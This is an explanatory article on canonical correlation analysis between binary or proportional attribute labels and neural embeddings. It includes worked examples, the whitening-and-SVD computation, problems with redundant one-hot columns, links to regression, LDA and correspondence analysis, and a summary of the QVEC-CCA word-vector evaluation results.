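# Canonical correlation analysis between attribute labels and embeddings

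## What canonical correlation analysis asks of labels and embeddings

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two tables that describe the same items in different ways. It finds a weighted sum of the columns in each table so that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible across the items. Researchers who study neural networks use it to compare labels that people understand, such as a word's suffixes or a user's age group, with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the same words or users. The individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so correlating them with labels is one way to learn what information they carry.

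### Two tables about the same words

The word2vec model, which Google researchers published in 2013, represents each word as a vector of numbers (300 in the Google News version). Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Stacking the vectors, one row per word, gives an embedding matrix, U.

An attribute matrix, A, has the same rows, but its columns are yes/no properties: 1 where the word has the property, 0 where it does not. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, took one of theirs from MorphoLex, a database that splits English words into roots and affixes. Five of its rows look like this:

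| Word | -er | -est | -less | -ly | -ness | -t | -y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weightier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| weightiest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| weightily | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| weightiness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| weightlessly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Their full comparison sets 81 suffix columns against the 300 word2vec dimensions for 15,342 words.

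A weighted sum reduces a row to one number by multiplying each entry by its column's weight and adding the results. With weight 1 on -er and -est and 0 on everything else, *weightier* and *weightiest* get 1 and the other three words get 0, so the sum marks comparative and superlative forms. Its mean over the five words is 0.4, and its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.24. The -t column contains only 1s in this extract, so its variance is 0 and it is useless here because nothing can vary with a constant.

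The Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns move together. To compute it, we multiply the two columns' deviations from their means for each word, average these products, and divide by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). The result lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying a column by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the correlation unchanged.

Now suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the embeddings had two dimensions instead of 300, with these invented values:

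| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum of the two | Has -er or -est |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weightier | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| weightiest | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| weightily | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| weightiness | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| weightlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each dimension on its own has a correlation of only 0.33 with the last column. Their sum has a correlation of 1.

### What the method maximises

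In that example a person chose the weights on both sides. CCA searches for both sets of weights at once. Write $w_A$ for a list with one weight per attribute and $w_U$ for a list with one weight per embedding dimension. The first canonical correlation is then

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_A,\; w_U} \operatorname{corr}(A w_A,\; U w_U)$$

or in words, the highest Pearson correlation that any weighted sum of attributes can reach with any weighted sum of embedding dimensions. The winning coefficients are the canonical weights. The two columns they produce, $A w_A$ and $U w_U$, hold one value per item each and go by the name of canonical variates. A canonical component is such a pair of weighted sums together with its correlation.

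One component rarely captures the whole relation between two tables. An unrestricted second search would return the first pair again, or a near-copy. CCA therefore requires every later variate to be uncorrelated with all the earlier variates from both tables, and maximises the correlation again under that restriction, so each new component describes something the previous ones left out. The correlations run from highest to lowest, and there are at most as many as the narrower table has columns, which is 81 in the suffix comparison. The restriction applies to the variates, not the attributes behind them, so the same suffix can have weight in several components. A component is usually a mix of attributes with no obvious name.

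The small example also has a second component, the difference between the two coordinates, which is the only combination of them uncorrelated with their sum. Its values for the five words are 4, −4, 2, −2 and 0. These values have no meaning, but weights of 4 on -er, −4 on -est, 2 on -ly, −2 on -ness and −2 on -less reproduce them exactly, for another correlation of 1. With seven columns and only five words, some set of weights can fit any values. In real studies, researchers need far more items than columns, and they need to check how high the correlations would go on shuffled data.

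### Why single dimensions do not match single attributes

QVEC, a 2015 evaluation score for word vectors, is simpler than canonical correlation analysis. It aligns each embedding dimension with at most one linguistic property and adds up the correlations. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, found two faults in it. The total grows with the number of dimensions, so scores for vectors of different lengths cannot be compared. It also changes when the axes rotate, although the axes of word embeddings are generally arbitrary. The paper replaces QVEC with QVEC-CCA, the first canonical correlation between the embeddings and the linguistic properties.

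The arbitrariness comes from how such models learn. Word2vec scores a word against a context by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so the training objective doesn't favour one set of axes over another. In the invented example, turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the first new dimension proportional to the sum of the old two. The distances between words don't change, but a dimension-by-dimension search now finds a perfect match with the comparative and superlative forms, up from 0.33 before the rotation. CCA gives the same answer both times, because any weighted sum of the old dimensions is also a weighted sum of the new ones. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for using CCA on a different problem, the overlap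 between a model's embedding of raw medical data and its embedding of the features that clinicians look at.

The axes are less arbitrary in the many network layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, because this singles out the neurons' own axes. Even there, a useful quantity may depend on many neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two image classifiers from different random starting points and used a variant of CCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 of these directions were enough for nearly the full accuracy. Accuracy dropped when the researchers expressed the first 20 directions with only the 100 neurons that contributed most to those directions, and they concluded that each direction involved five or more neurons on average. Because the directions came from comparing two networks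 and not from labels, this is evidence about useful information in general, and a single neuron could still encode a particular attribute.

### From angles between spaces to neural networks

The statistician Harold Hotelling developed the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) to find relations between two sets of measurements that don't depend on the choice of axes, so they stay the same under any linear recombination within each set. Suppose one researcher records a person's shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, and another records shoulder height and total height. Both have the same information, so their results about how body size relates to something else should agree.

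Hotelling's first worked example used four tests on 140 seventh-grade pupils: reading speed, reading power, arithmetic speed and arithmetic power. The highest correlation between a reading test and an arithmetic test was 0.24, for the two speed tests. The best pair of weighted sums had a correlation of 0.39. The second canonical correlation was 0.07, smaller than its standard error of about 0.085, and Hotelling concluded that the data gave evidence of only one common factor. Speed and power have opposite signs in both sums. The weights therefore show, as the correlation alone cannot, that the quantity reading and arithmetic shared most strongly was closer to being fast relative to one's power than to being good at tests overall.

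In 1875 the French mathematician Jordan had already treated the geometry behind the method, the angles between flat spaces of any dimension, in *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. Hotelling spelled out how such angles relate to correlations. A column of N values, once its mean is subtracted, can be treated as a point in a space of N dimensions. The correlation between two columns is then the cosine of the angle between the lines that join their points to the origin. All the weighted sums of the attribute columns fill one flat space, and those of the embedding columns fill another. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between a line in one space and a line in the other. It is 1 if the spaces share a line and 0 if every line in one is perpendicular to every line in the other. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear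 subspaces*, later supplied accurate ways of computing these angles and listed canonical correlations as an important application.

Raghu and colleagues introduced CCA for comparing the layers of deep networks, and they mention earlier uses in training multilingual word embeddings and in comparing modelled with measured brain activity. Before their work, Tsvetkov and colleagues had used CCA to compare word vectors with a table of linguistic annotations. Comparisons between labels and embeddings have since spread well beyond word vectors. Guo and colleagues apply CCA to sentences and to users of a film-rating site as well as to words, and *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) applies it to speech models and linguistic categories.

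### Readable, additive, in use

CCA directly addresses only whether attributes are linearly readable from embeddings. A researcher who finds high correlations between labels and embeddings may also want to claim that the embedding has an additive structure or that the model uses the attributes. These three claims differ considerably in strength.

An attribute is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions predicts it. When the attribute matrix has a single column, the first canonical correlation is the correlation between that column and its best linear prediction from the embedding. With 81 columns, it is the same correlation for the weighted sum of suffix columns that the embedding predicts best. A high value therefore shows that some combination of suffixes is readable, but -ness on its own may not be. The embedding can also contain the information when the value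 is low. If words in -ness lay at both ends of some direction, with all other words in between, a nonlinear rule could pick them out but a weighted sum along that direction could not.

Finding that an attribute can be read from embeddings also does little to explain why. Word2vec treats each word as an indivisible unit and has no access to its spelling, so any correlation with -ly must come from the contexts in which adverbs appear. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same difficulty. In some cases, a linear probe (a small predictor fitted to a model's internal vectors) could predict one attribute from representations that mainly encoded another.

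Embeddings have additive structure if each item's embedding is close to the sum of one fixed vector per attribute. The vector for *weightily*, for example, would be roughly a vector for the root plus one for each suffix. The attributes must then predict most of what the embedding contains. A canonical correlation doesn't show whether they do, because it ignores scale. In a worked example by Tello Ayala and colleagues, one factor has twice the variance of another in the embedding (0.02 against 0.01), but both have a correlation of 0.3 with their counterparts in the expert view. The correlations would be the same even if one factor had a thousand times the variance of the other. Guo and colleagues therefore use CCA to test for a linear relation, then test separately for additive structure by trying to rebuild held-out embeddings from attribute vectors.

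In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from the internal vectors of the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% balanced accuracy, and the speech sound with 70.3%. They argue that these accuracies don't establish which of the two contributes more to the vectors. To compare the contributions, they predict the vectors from the labels and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets without each set of labels.

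*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under demanding conditions, readability implies additive structure for concepts with two values each. The conditions are that linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts must be right about all the others, and that retraining them on a different permitted selection must not change their predicted probabilities. The paper finds only partial additive structure in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO.

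Whether a model uses an attribute depends on what happens after the embedding. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026) points out that when a probe accurately predicts a concept from a model's vectors, this does not necessarily show that the model relies on the concept for its own predictions. Shen and colleagues accept the same limit for their reversed method, since it observes the model without intervening in it. CCA is also observational. It relates a table of labels to a table of embeddings, and its result would be the same if every later stage of the model did not use the directions it found. To show use, a researcher has to alter those directions inside the running model and see whether the output changes.

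## How the canonical correlations are computed from a binary matrix

A few standard matrix operations compute every CCA component at once, without a search through the infinitely many possible pairs of weighted sums. These operations work on 0/1 columns exactly as they do on continuous measurements. Yes/no labels do create complications, mainly because some attribute columns repeat information already in other columns. For certain kinds of label, CCA is also equivalent to a method that statisticians know by another name.

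### From two tables to one matrix

The calculation starts by centring both tables, which means subtracting from each column its mean. The mean of a 0/1 column is the share of items that have the attribute. If 10% of the words in a table have the suffix -ly, the centred column holds 0.9 for those words and −0.1 for all the others. Write $A_c$ and $U_c$ for the centred tables and $n$ for the number of items. CCA then needs only three covariance matrices:

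$$C_{AA} = \tfrac{1}{n} A_c^\top A_c, \qquad C_{UU} = \tfrac{1}{n} U_c^\top U_c, \qquad C_{AU} = \tfrac{1}{n} A_c^\top U_c$$

A covariance is a correlation before dividing by the standard deviations. $C_{AA}$ holds the covariances among the attributes, $C_{UU}$ those among the embedding dimensions, and $C_{AU}$ those between attributes and dimensions.

Suppose the attributes are yes/no, a share $p_j$ of the items has attribute $j$, and a share $p_{jk}$ has both $j$ and $k$. The variance of attribute $j$ is then $p_j(1-p_j)$, and its covariance with attribute $k$ is $p_{jk} - p_j p_k$. The row of $C_{AU}$ for attribute $j$ is $p_j(\bar{u}_j - \bar{u})$, where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average embedding of the items that have the attribute and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all items. The calculation therefore links labels to embeddings only through one average embedding per attribute. If the items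 with an attribute are unusually spread out in the embedding space but their average embedding equals the overall average, the attribute's row is all zeros.

The variance of a weighted sum $A_c w_A$ is $w_A^\top C_{AA} w_A$, and its covariance with $U_c w_U$ is $w_A^\top C_{AU} w_U$. Correlation ignores scale, so Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, require both sums to have variance 1. Covariance and correlation are then the same number, and the problem becomes

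$$\max_{w_A,\,w_U} \; w_A^\top C_{AU}\, w_U \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_A^\top C_{AA} w_A = 1, \;\; w_U^\top C_{UU} w_U = 1$$

The constraints are awkward because the columns within each table correlate with one another. Whitening, a change of coordinates that makes all columns uncorrelated with variance 1, gets rid of this. The matrix that does it for the attributes is $C_{AA}^{-1/2}$. To find it, we write $C_{AA} = V \Lambda V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors) and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each of them (the eigenvalues). Then

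$$C_{AA}^{-1/2} = V \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top$$

divides each direction by its standard deviation. $C_{UU}^{-1/2}$ does the same for the embeddings. The whitened tables are $A_c C_{AA}^{-1/2}$ and $U_c C_{UU}^{-1/2}$, and their cross-covariance is

$$K = C_{AA}^{-1/2}\, C_{AU}\, C_{UU}^{-1/2}$$

In whitened coordinates, a weighted sum has variance 1 exactly when its weight vector has length 1. The remaining step is to find two vectors of length 1, $g$ and $h$, that maximize $g^\top K h$.

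The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this. It writes any matrix as

$$K = G D H^\top = \sum_k \rho_k\, g_k h_k^\top$$

where the columns $g_k$ of $G$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the columns $h_k$ of $H$ likewise, and $D$ is diagonal with entries $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, the singular values. For any $g$ and $h$ of length 1, $g^\top K h$ is at most $\rho_1$, and it reaches $\rho_1$ at $g_1$ and $h_1$. The singular values are therefore the canonical correlations. The requirement that later variates be uncorrelated with earlier ones needs no extra work, because perpendicular vectors in whitened coordinates give uncorrelated sums.

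The last step takes the singular vectors back to the original columns:

$$w_{A,k} = C_{AA}^{-1/2} g_k, \qquad w_{U,k} = C_{UU}^{-1/2} h_k$$

These are the canonical weights. Only the relative signs of a component's weights are meaningful, since flipping all of them in both tables leaves the correlation unchanged. If two canonical correlations are exactly equal, the directions of their components are arbitrary too, since any rotation of the two components into each other works equally well.

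In a worked example, Uurtio and colleagues generated 60 items with four random variables in one table and three in the other. Each of the three was a noisy copy of a different variable in the first table, one with its sign reversed. The canonical correlations were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92. The first component captured almost only the strongest of these relations, with weights of −0.99 and −0.97 on the two variables involved. The other two components had similar correlations and mixed the relations. In the second, for instance, the largest weight in the four-variable table was −0.83, but two other variables had weights of −0.41 each. The variable that was not copied had a weight of at most 0.10 in absolute value in every component.

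Software may compute the same correlations in other ways. Hotelling's original solution uses the eigenvalues of $C_{UU}^{-1} C_{AU}^\top C_{AA}^{-1} C_{AU}$, which are the squared canonical correlations. Björck and Golub's procedure factors each centred table into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a triangular matrix, $A_c = Q_A R_A$ and $U_c = Q_U R_U$, then takes the SVD of $Q_A^\top Q_U$, without computing covariance matrices. Since $Q_A$ and $Q_U$ are whitened tables up to a constant factor, the singular values are again the canonical correlations. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues use this version in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) because it is more concise and numerically more stable.

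### Eight items by hand

An example small enough to check by hand has eight items, one for each combination of three factors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $e$, each +1 or −1. Only $a_1$ and $a_2$ are labelled attributes. The embedding has two dimensions, $u_1 = a_1 + e$ and $u_2 = 2a_2 + a_1 a_2$. The product $a_1 a_2$ is an interaction that makes the effect of $a_2$ on the embedding three times as large when $a_1$ is +1 as when it is −1.

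| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $e$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | −3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Every column already has mean 0. The attributes have variance 1 and covariance 0. The squares of $u_1$ average 2, those of $u_2$ average 5, and the products of $u_1$ and $u_2$ average 0. Attribute $a_1$ has covariance 1 with $u_1$ and 0 with $u_2$, while $a_2$ has 0 with $u_1$ and 2 with $u_2$. This gives

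$$C_{AA} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_{UU} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_{AU} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attributes need no whitening. Whitening the embedding divides $u_1$ by $\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2$ by $\sqrt{5}$, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1/\sqrt{2} & 0 \\ 0 & 2/\sqrt{5} \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries are those entries in descending order. The first canonical correlation is $2/\sqrt{5} = 0.894$, between $a_2$ and $u_2$, and the second is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$, between $a_1$ and $u_1$. Mapping back gives weight 1 on $a_2$ and $1/\sqrt{5}$ on $u_2$ for the first component, and weight 1 on $a_1$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$ on $u_1$ for the second.

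The squared correlations, 4/5 and 1/2, are the shares of the variance of $u_2$ and $u_1$ that come additively from $a_2$ and $a_1$. The remaining fifth of the variance of $u_2$ comes from the interaction, and the remaining half of the variance of $u_1$ comes from the unlabelled factor $e$. Both count as variance that the attributes do not account for, although the interaction is determined by the labels and $e$ does not depend on them.

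### Recoding the labels and mixing the dimensions

Attribute tables usually contain 0 and 1 rather than −1 and +1. In that coding, the columns are $b_1 = (a_1+1)/2$ and $b_2 = (a_2+1)/2$. Both have variance 1/4, and their covariances with the embedding are half of what they were. Whitening multiplies each attribute by 2, which restores the same $K$, so the correlations are still 0.894 and 0.707. Only the attribute weights change, doubling to make up for the smaller spread of the columns.

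The embedding side allows much more drastic changes. Let $v_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $v_2 = u_1 - u_2$. Both new dimensions have variance 7, their covariance is −3, and each contains a mixture of everything. The highest correlation between a single new dimension and a single attribute is $2/\sqrt{7} = 0.756$. But the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$, and with $C_{AA}$ equal to the identity this works out as

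$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 7 & -3 \\ -3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4/5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the canonical correlations are 0.894 and 0.707 once more.

Mixing the embedding dimensions by any invertible matrix $M$ leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, for the same reason that rotating the axes did earlier. Since $U w = (UM)(M^{-1}w)$, the weights $M^{-1}w$ on the new dimensions give the same result as $w$ on the old ones. Invertible mixing of the attribute columns also leaves the correlations unchanged.

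This holds only if no dimension is dropped. If a researcher keeps $v_1$ and drops $v_2$, one component remains, with a correlation of $\sqrt{5/7} = 0.845$. Reducing an embedding to fewer dimensions before running CCA can therefore change the result, unlike rotating or rescaling it.

### Columns that add nothing

Whitening divides by standard deviations, so it fails if one of them is 0, which happens very often with binary labels. For example, a set of one-hot labels, such as one 0/1 column per age group, has exactly one 1 in each row. The columns therefore add up to 1 for every item, and to 0 after centring. Each centred column is minus the sum of the others, so a group of $K$ categories gives only $K-1$ independent columns.

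Guo and colleagues describe each of 6,040 users of a film-rating site with nine binary columns, two for gender and seven for age group. In each set, one column is determined by the others, so $(2-1) + (7-1) = 7$ independent columns remain. CCA between this table and the 50-dimensional user embeddings can therefore produce at most seven components. In general, the limit is the number of independent columns in the centred attribute table or the centred embedding table, whichever has fewer.

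Constant columns, exact duplicates and mirror images, where one attribute is present exactly when another is absent, have the same effect. The five-word suffix extract shown earlier has several of these problems. The -t column is constant. Every word has either -y or -less but never both, so these columns are mirror images. Each word also has exactly one of -er, -est, -ly and -ness, which makes those four suffixes an accidental one-hot group. Only four of the seven columns are independent. A larger vocabulary removes most of these coincidences, but rare attributes can still produce them, especially in subsets of the data. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015), which applies CCA to random resamples of a dataset, warns that the problem is then very likely to be degenerate.

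On a computer, the failure may not raise an error. Rounding can turn an eigenvalue of exactly 0 into something like $10^{-17}$, and whitening then multiplies that direction, which contains only rounding error, by about 300 million. The output may include extra, meaningless components. Two remedies are to leave out one column per group or to whiten only along directions whose variance is clearly above 0, and both give the same correlations. Ridge regularisation, which adds a small constant to every variance, also makes the matrix invertible, but it changes the result somewhat.

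The choice of remedy does affect the weights. Adding the same number to the weights of all seven age groups shifts the variate by a constant, which centring removes. Weights of 1 and −1 on two genders are therefore equivalent to weights of 2 and 0. Only the differences between weights within a one-hot group are meaningful. A category that the researcher left out has an implied weight of 0.

Binary columns also undermine the textbook significance tests for canonical correlations. These tests assume normally distributed data, which a column of 0s and 1s cannot be, and Winkler and colleagues describe them as sensitive to departures from normality. The algebra above does not assume normality, so the correlations remain valid as descriptions of the data at hand.

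### Special cases with other names

With a single attribute, $C_{AA}$ is one number, the variance $\sigma^2$, and $C_{AU}$ is a single row $c^\top$. $K$ is then also a single row, and its only singular value is its length:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{c^\top C_{UU}^{-1}\, c}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the attribute from the embedding, so $\rho$ is the multiple correlation. The embedding weights are proportional to the regression coefficients $C_{UU}^{-1} c$. For a single yes/no label, CCA is therefore equivalent to a linear probe fitted by least squares.

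One-hot labels for a single set of categories lead to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for finding the directions that best separate known groups. Take any weighted sum of embedding dimensions. The best that one-hot columns can do to match it is to assign each item the average value of its group. The squared correlation between the sum and these group averages is the share of its variance that lies between the groups. With $S_B$ for the covariance of the group averages and $S_W$ for the covariance of the items around their group averages, CCA and LDA maximise

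$$\rho^2 = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top (S_B + S_W)\, w} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w} = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second quantity increases with the first, so both methods choose the same directions. In the eight-item example, the two groups that $a_2$ defines have averages of 2 and −2 on $u_2$, with a variance of 1 around those averages. The between-group variance is 4, so $\rho^2 = 4/5$ and the LDA ratio is 4.

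Bartlett pointed out this connection in 1938, and many later papers have stated it, including *Canonical Correlation Forests* and *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012). It makes the attribute weights easy to interpret because, apart from the arbitrary constant, each category's weight is the average of the embedding variate over the items in that category, divided by $\rho$. For example, if a component orders seven age groups from youngest to oldest, the groups' average positions along one direction of the embedding have the same order.

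The equivalence holds for one set of mutually exclusive categories, and recoding several attributes as one set can change the correlations. Suppose we replace $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the eight-item example with four one-hot columns, one for each combination of the two. These supply three independent columns, which together can express $a_1$, $a_2$ and their product $a_1 a_2$. Dimension $u_2$ is then an exact weighted sum of the label columns, so the first canonical correlation rises from 0.894 to 1, while the second stays at 0.707. Similarly, 14 columns for all combinations of two genders and seven age groups would allow 13 components, where separate columns allow seven. A correlation computed from the combination columns is not evidence that gender and age have separate, additive effects, because each combination can have its own effect.

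If both tables consist of one-hot labels, CCA becomes correspondence analysis, a method for studying a table of counts. This would arise if a researcher sorted the embeddings into clusters and kept only the cluster of each item. Liu, Niang and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables*, set out the link. With $p_{ij}$ for the share of items in category $i$ and cluster $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ for the totals, CCA amounts to an SVD of the matrix with entries

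$$\frac{p_{ij} - p_i\, p_j}{\sqrt{p_i\, p_j}}$$

Each entry compares the observed share of items with the share expected if category and cluster were independent. Suppose one cluster of speech sounds contains 40 vowels and 10 consonants, and the other contains 10 vowels and 40 consonants. The entries are then 0.3 or −0.3, and the only canonical correlation is 0.6. The squared canonical correlations always add up to the table's chi-squared statistic divided by the number of items.

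Centring is especially important here. Without it, weighting all categories equally and all clusters equally produces two identical columns of 1s, so the first component has a correlation of 1 but is meaningless. Liu and colleagues call this the trivial solution. Centring removes it, and the number of remaining components is at most one less than the number of categories or the number of clusters, whichever is smaller. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) derives the same link and notes that it could be used to extend correspondence analysis to more than two sets of categories.

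### Labels that overlap

An item can have several suffixes or sentence concepts, or none, so they are multi-label rather than one-hot. Whitening therefore accounts for the covariance between columns as well as rescaling them. If two concepts nearly always occur together, their average embeddings will be similar whichever one the model encodes, and accounting for their covariance keeps the overlap from being counted twice.

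Sun, Ji and Ye (2008), in *A Least Squares Formulation for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show how to use regression in this case. They use least squares to predict the whitened labels, rather than the raw ones, from the data. The resulting projection matches that of CCA up to a rotation if two conditions hold. The label columns must be linearly independent after centring, which rules out a complete one-hot group, and the data must have $n-1$ linearly independent dimensions, the most possible for $n$ centred items.

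When the second condition holds, the data can reproduce any centred column, and Sun and colleagues prove that all canonical correlations with the labels are then exactly 1. Their experiments suggest that such a correlation may be of little use for predicting labels on new data. They used images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos, each labelled with a varying number of descriptive terms, and made sure that the images had more features than there were training items. They then trained a classifier on the CCA projections and tested it on new images. Its average ROC score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.53 and 0.55 across five datasets. A version of the regression that sets many weights to zero reached 0.70 to 0.72 on the same data, so the features did contain usable information about the terms that the unrestricted fit had mostly missed.

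### A hidden scale behind each yes or no

The calculations so far treat 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers. Another approach treats them as records of whether a continuous quantity is above a threshold. For example, the label "high blood pressure" marks patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value. Thresholding weakens correlations. If two normally distributed quantities have correlation $r$ and we split one at its median, the correlation between the resulting 0/1 column and the other quantity is only about $0.8r$.

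Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, try to recover the correlations from before the variables were cut into 0s and 1s. They assume that each binary column comes from a hidden continuous variable and is 1 when that variable exceeds a fixed threshold. They also assume that all the continuous variables, hidden and observed, would follow a joint normal distribution after a suitable increasing transformation of each.

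Their estimate starts from Kendall's tau, a measure that uses only the order of the values. For every pair of items it asks whether the item that is higher on one variable is also higher on the other, and it takes the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. The share of 1s in a binary column gives its threshold. A formula called a bridge function then converts tau into the correlation that must have produced it. For a binary column that is 1 for half of the items and a continuous column, it simplifies to

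$$r = \sqrt{2}\, \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi \tau}{2}\right)$$

so that a tau of 0.3 implies a hidden correlation of 0.64. The researchers do this for every pair of columns, adjust the resulting matrix so that it is a valid correlation matrix, and run a form of CCA that favours solutions with few non-zero weights.

In simulations with 100 items and a true canonical correlation of 0.9, this method recovered the relation better overall than the alternatives, and its accuracy barely changed when the variables underwent exponential or cubic transformations. The simulations mostly used variables with many zeros rather than binary ones. Every method did worse when one table was binary than when it was continuous, because a yes/no label contains less information.

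The method also performed best on data from 500 breast cancer patients, with an average correlation of 0.913 on patients not used for fitting. The same algorithm with ordinary Pearson correlations reached 0.857, and classical CCA, which had to fit 891 genes and 431 micro RNAs, reached 0.004. However, neither table was binary. Part of the gap between 0.913 and 0.857 may also arise because 0.913 is an estimate of a hidden correlation, whereas the other figures are correlations between observed values.

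The assumptions are often hard to defend for labels and embeddings. A hidden scale is plausible for a label such as "positive review", but a word either has the suffix -ness or doesn't. One-hot groups contradict the model. An item can never belong to two age groups, but two hidden normal variables will both exceed their thresholds for some items unless their correlation is −1, and three or more categories cannot all have correlations of −1 with each other. The method also lacks the invariance of ordinary CCA. It uses the order of values within each embedding dimension and favors solutions with few dimensions. Both depend on the axes, so rotating word embeddings could change the result.

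## Studies of word, sentence and user embeddings

An early use of CCA between labels and embeddings was to rank sets of word vectors without testing each set in a full application. Later studies tested one embedding at a time for any linear relation to a table of attributes.

### QVEC-CCA and its linguistic tables

In 2016, the direct way to compare word vectors was to train the same system, such as a sentiment classifier, on each set of vectors and see which version performed best. Retraining often takes a lot of computation, so Tsvetkov and colleagues looked for a score that was quick to compute and would predict the outcome. The existing QVEC score matched single dimensions with single linguistic properties, so it depended on the arbitrary choice of axes and grew with the number of dimensions. QVEC-CCA is the first canonical correlation between the vectors and a table of linguistic properties.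 It does not change when the axes rotate and cannot exceed 1. Extra dimensions still usually raise the score a little, and they never lower it because CCA can give them weights of 0.

The table for word meaning came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked the sense of each word according to WordNet, a large lexical database of English. WordNet sorts senses into broad classes such as animal, food and motion. The table covers 4,199 nouns and verbs that occur at least five times in SemCor, with 26 columns for noun classes and 15 for verb classes. Its entries are proportions, not 0s and 1s:

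| Word | Noun: animal | Noun: food | Verb: motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| duck | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| chicken | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In these texts, *duck* is an animal 31% of the time and a movement 69% of the time. CCA handles proportions the same way as yes/no labels. Each full row adds up to 1, as in a one-hot group, so one of the 41 columns is redundant and CCA can find at most 40 components.

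A second table, for grammar, gives the part-of-speech tags of 10,865 words in the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus, with one column for each of the 45 tags. *Spring* is tagged as a noun in 94% of its occurrences, while *fall* is tagged as a noun in 49% and as a verb in 43%.

The researchers trained 21 word-vector models, including several variants of word2vec and older models based on counts of co-occurring words. They scored each model, tested it in five kinds of application, and correlated the scores with the test results across models. They did the same for QVEC and for three word-similarity tests, which check whether words that people consider similar have similar vectors.

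| Score | Newsgroup topics | Metaphor detection | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| MEN (similarity) | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| WS-353 (similarity) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| SimLex (similarity) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |

For QVEC and QVEC-CCA, the first three columns use the SemCor table and the last two use the Penn Treebank table. A value of 0.93 means that models with a higher canonical correlation were also better at sentiment analysis. Like the other figures, it is not itself a canonical correlation, and it could occur even if all the canonical correlations were low.

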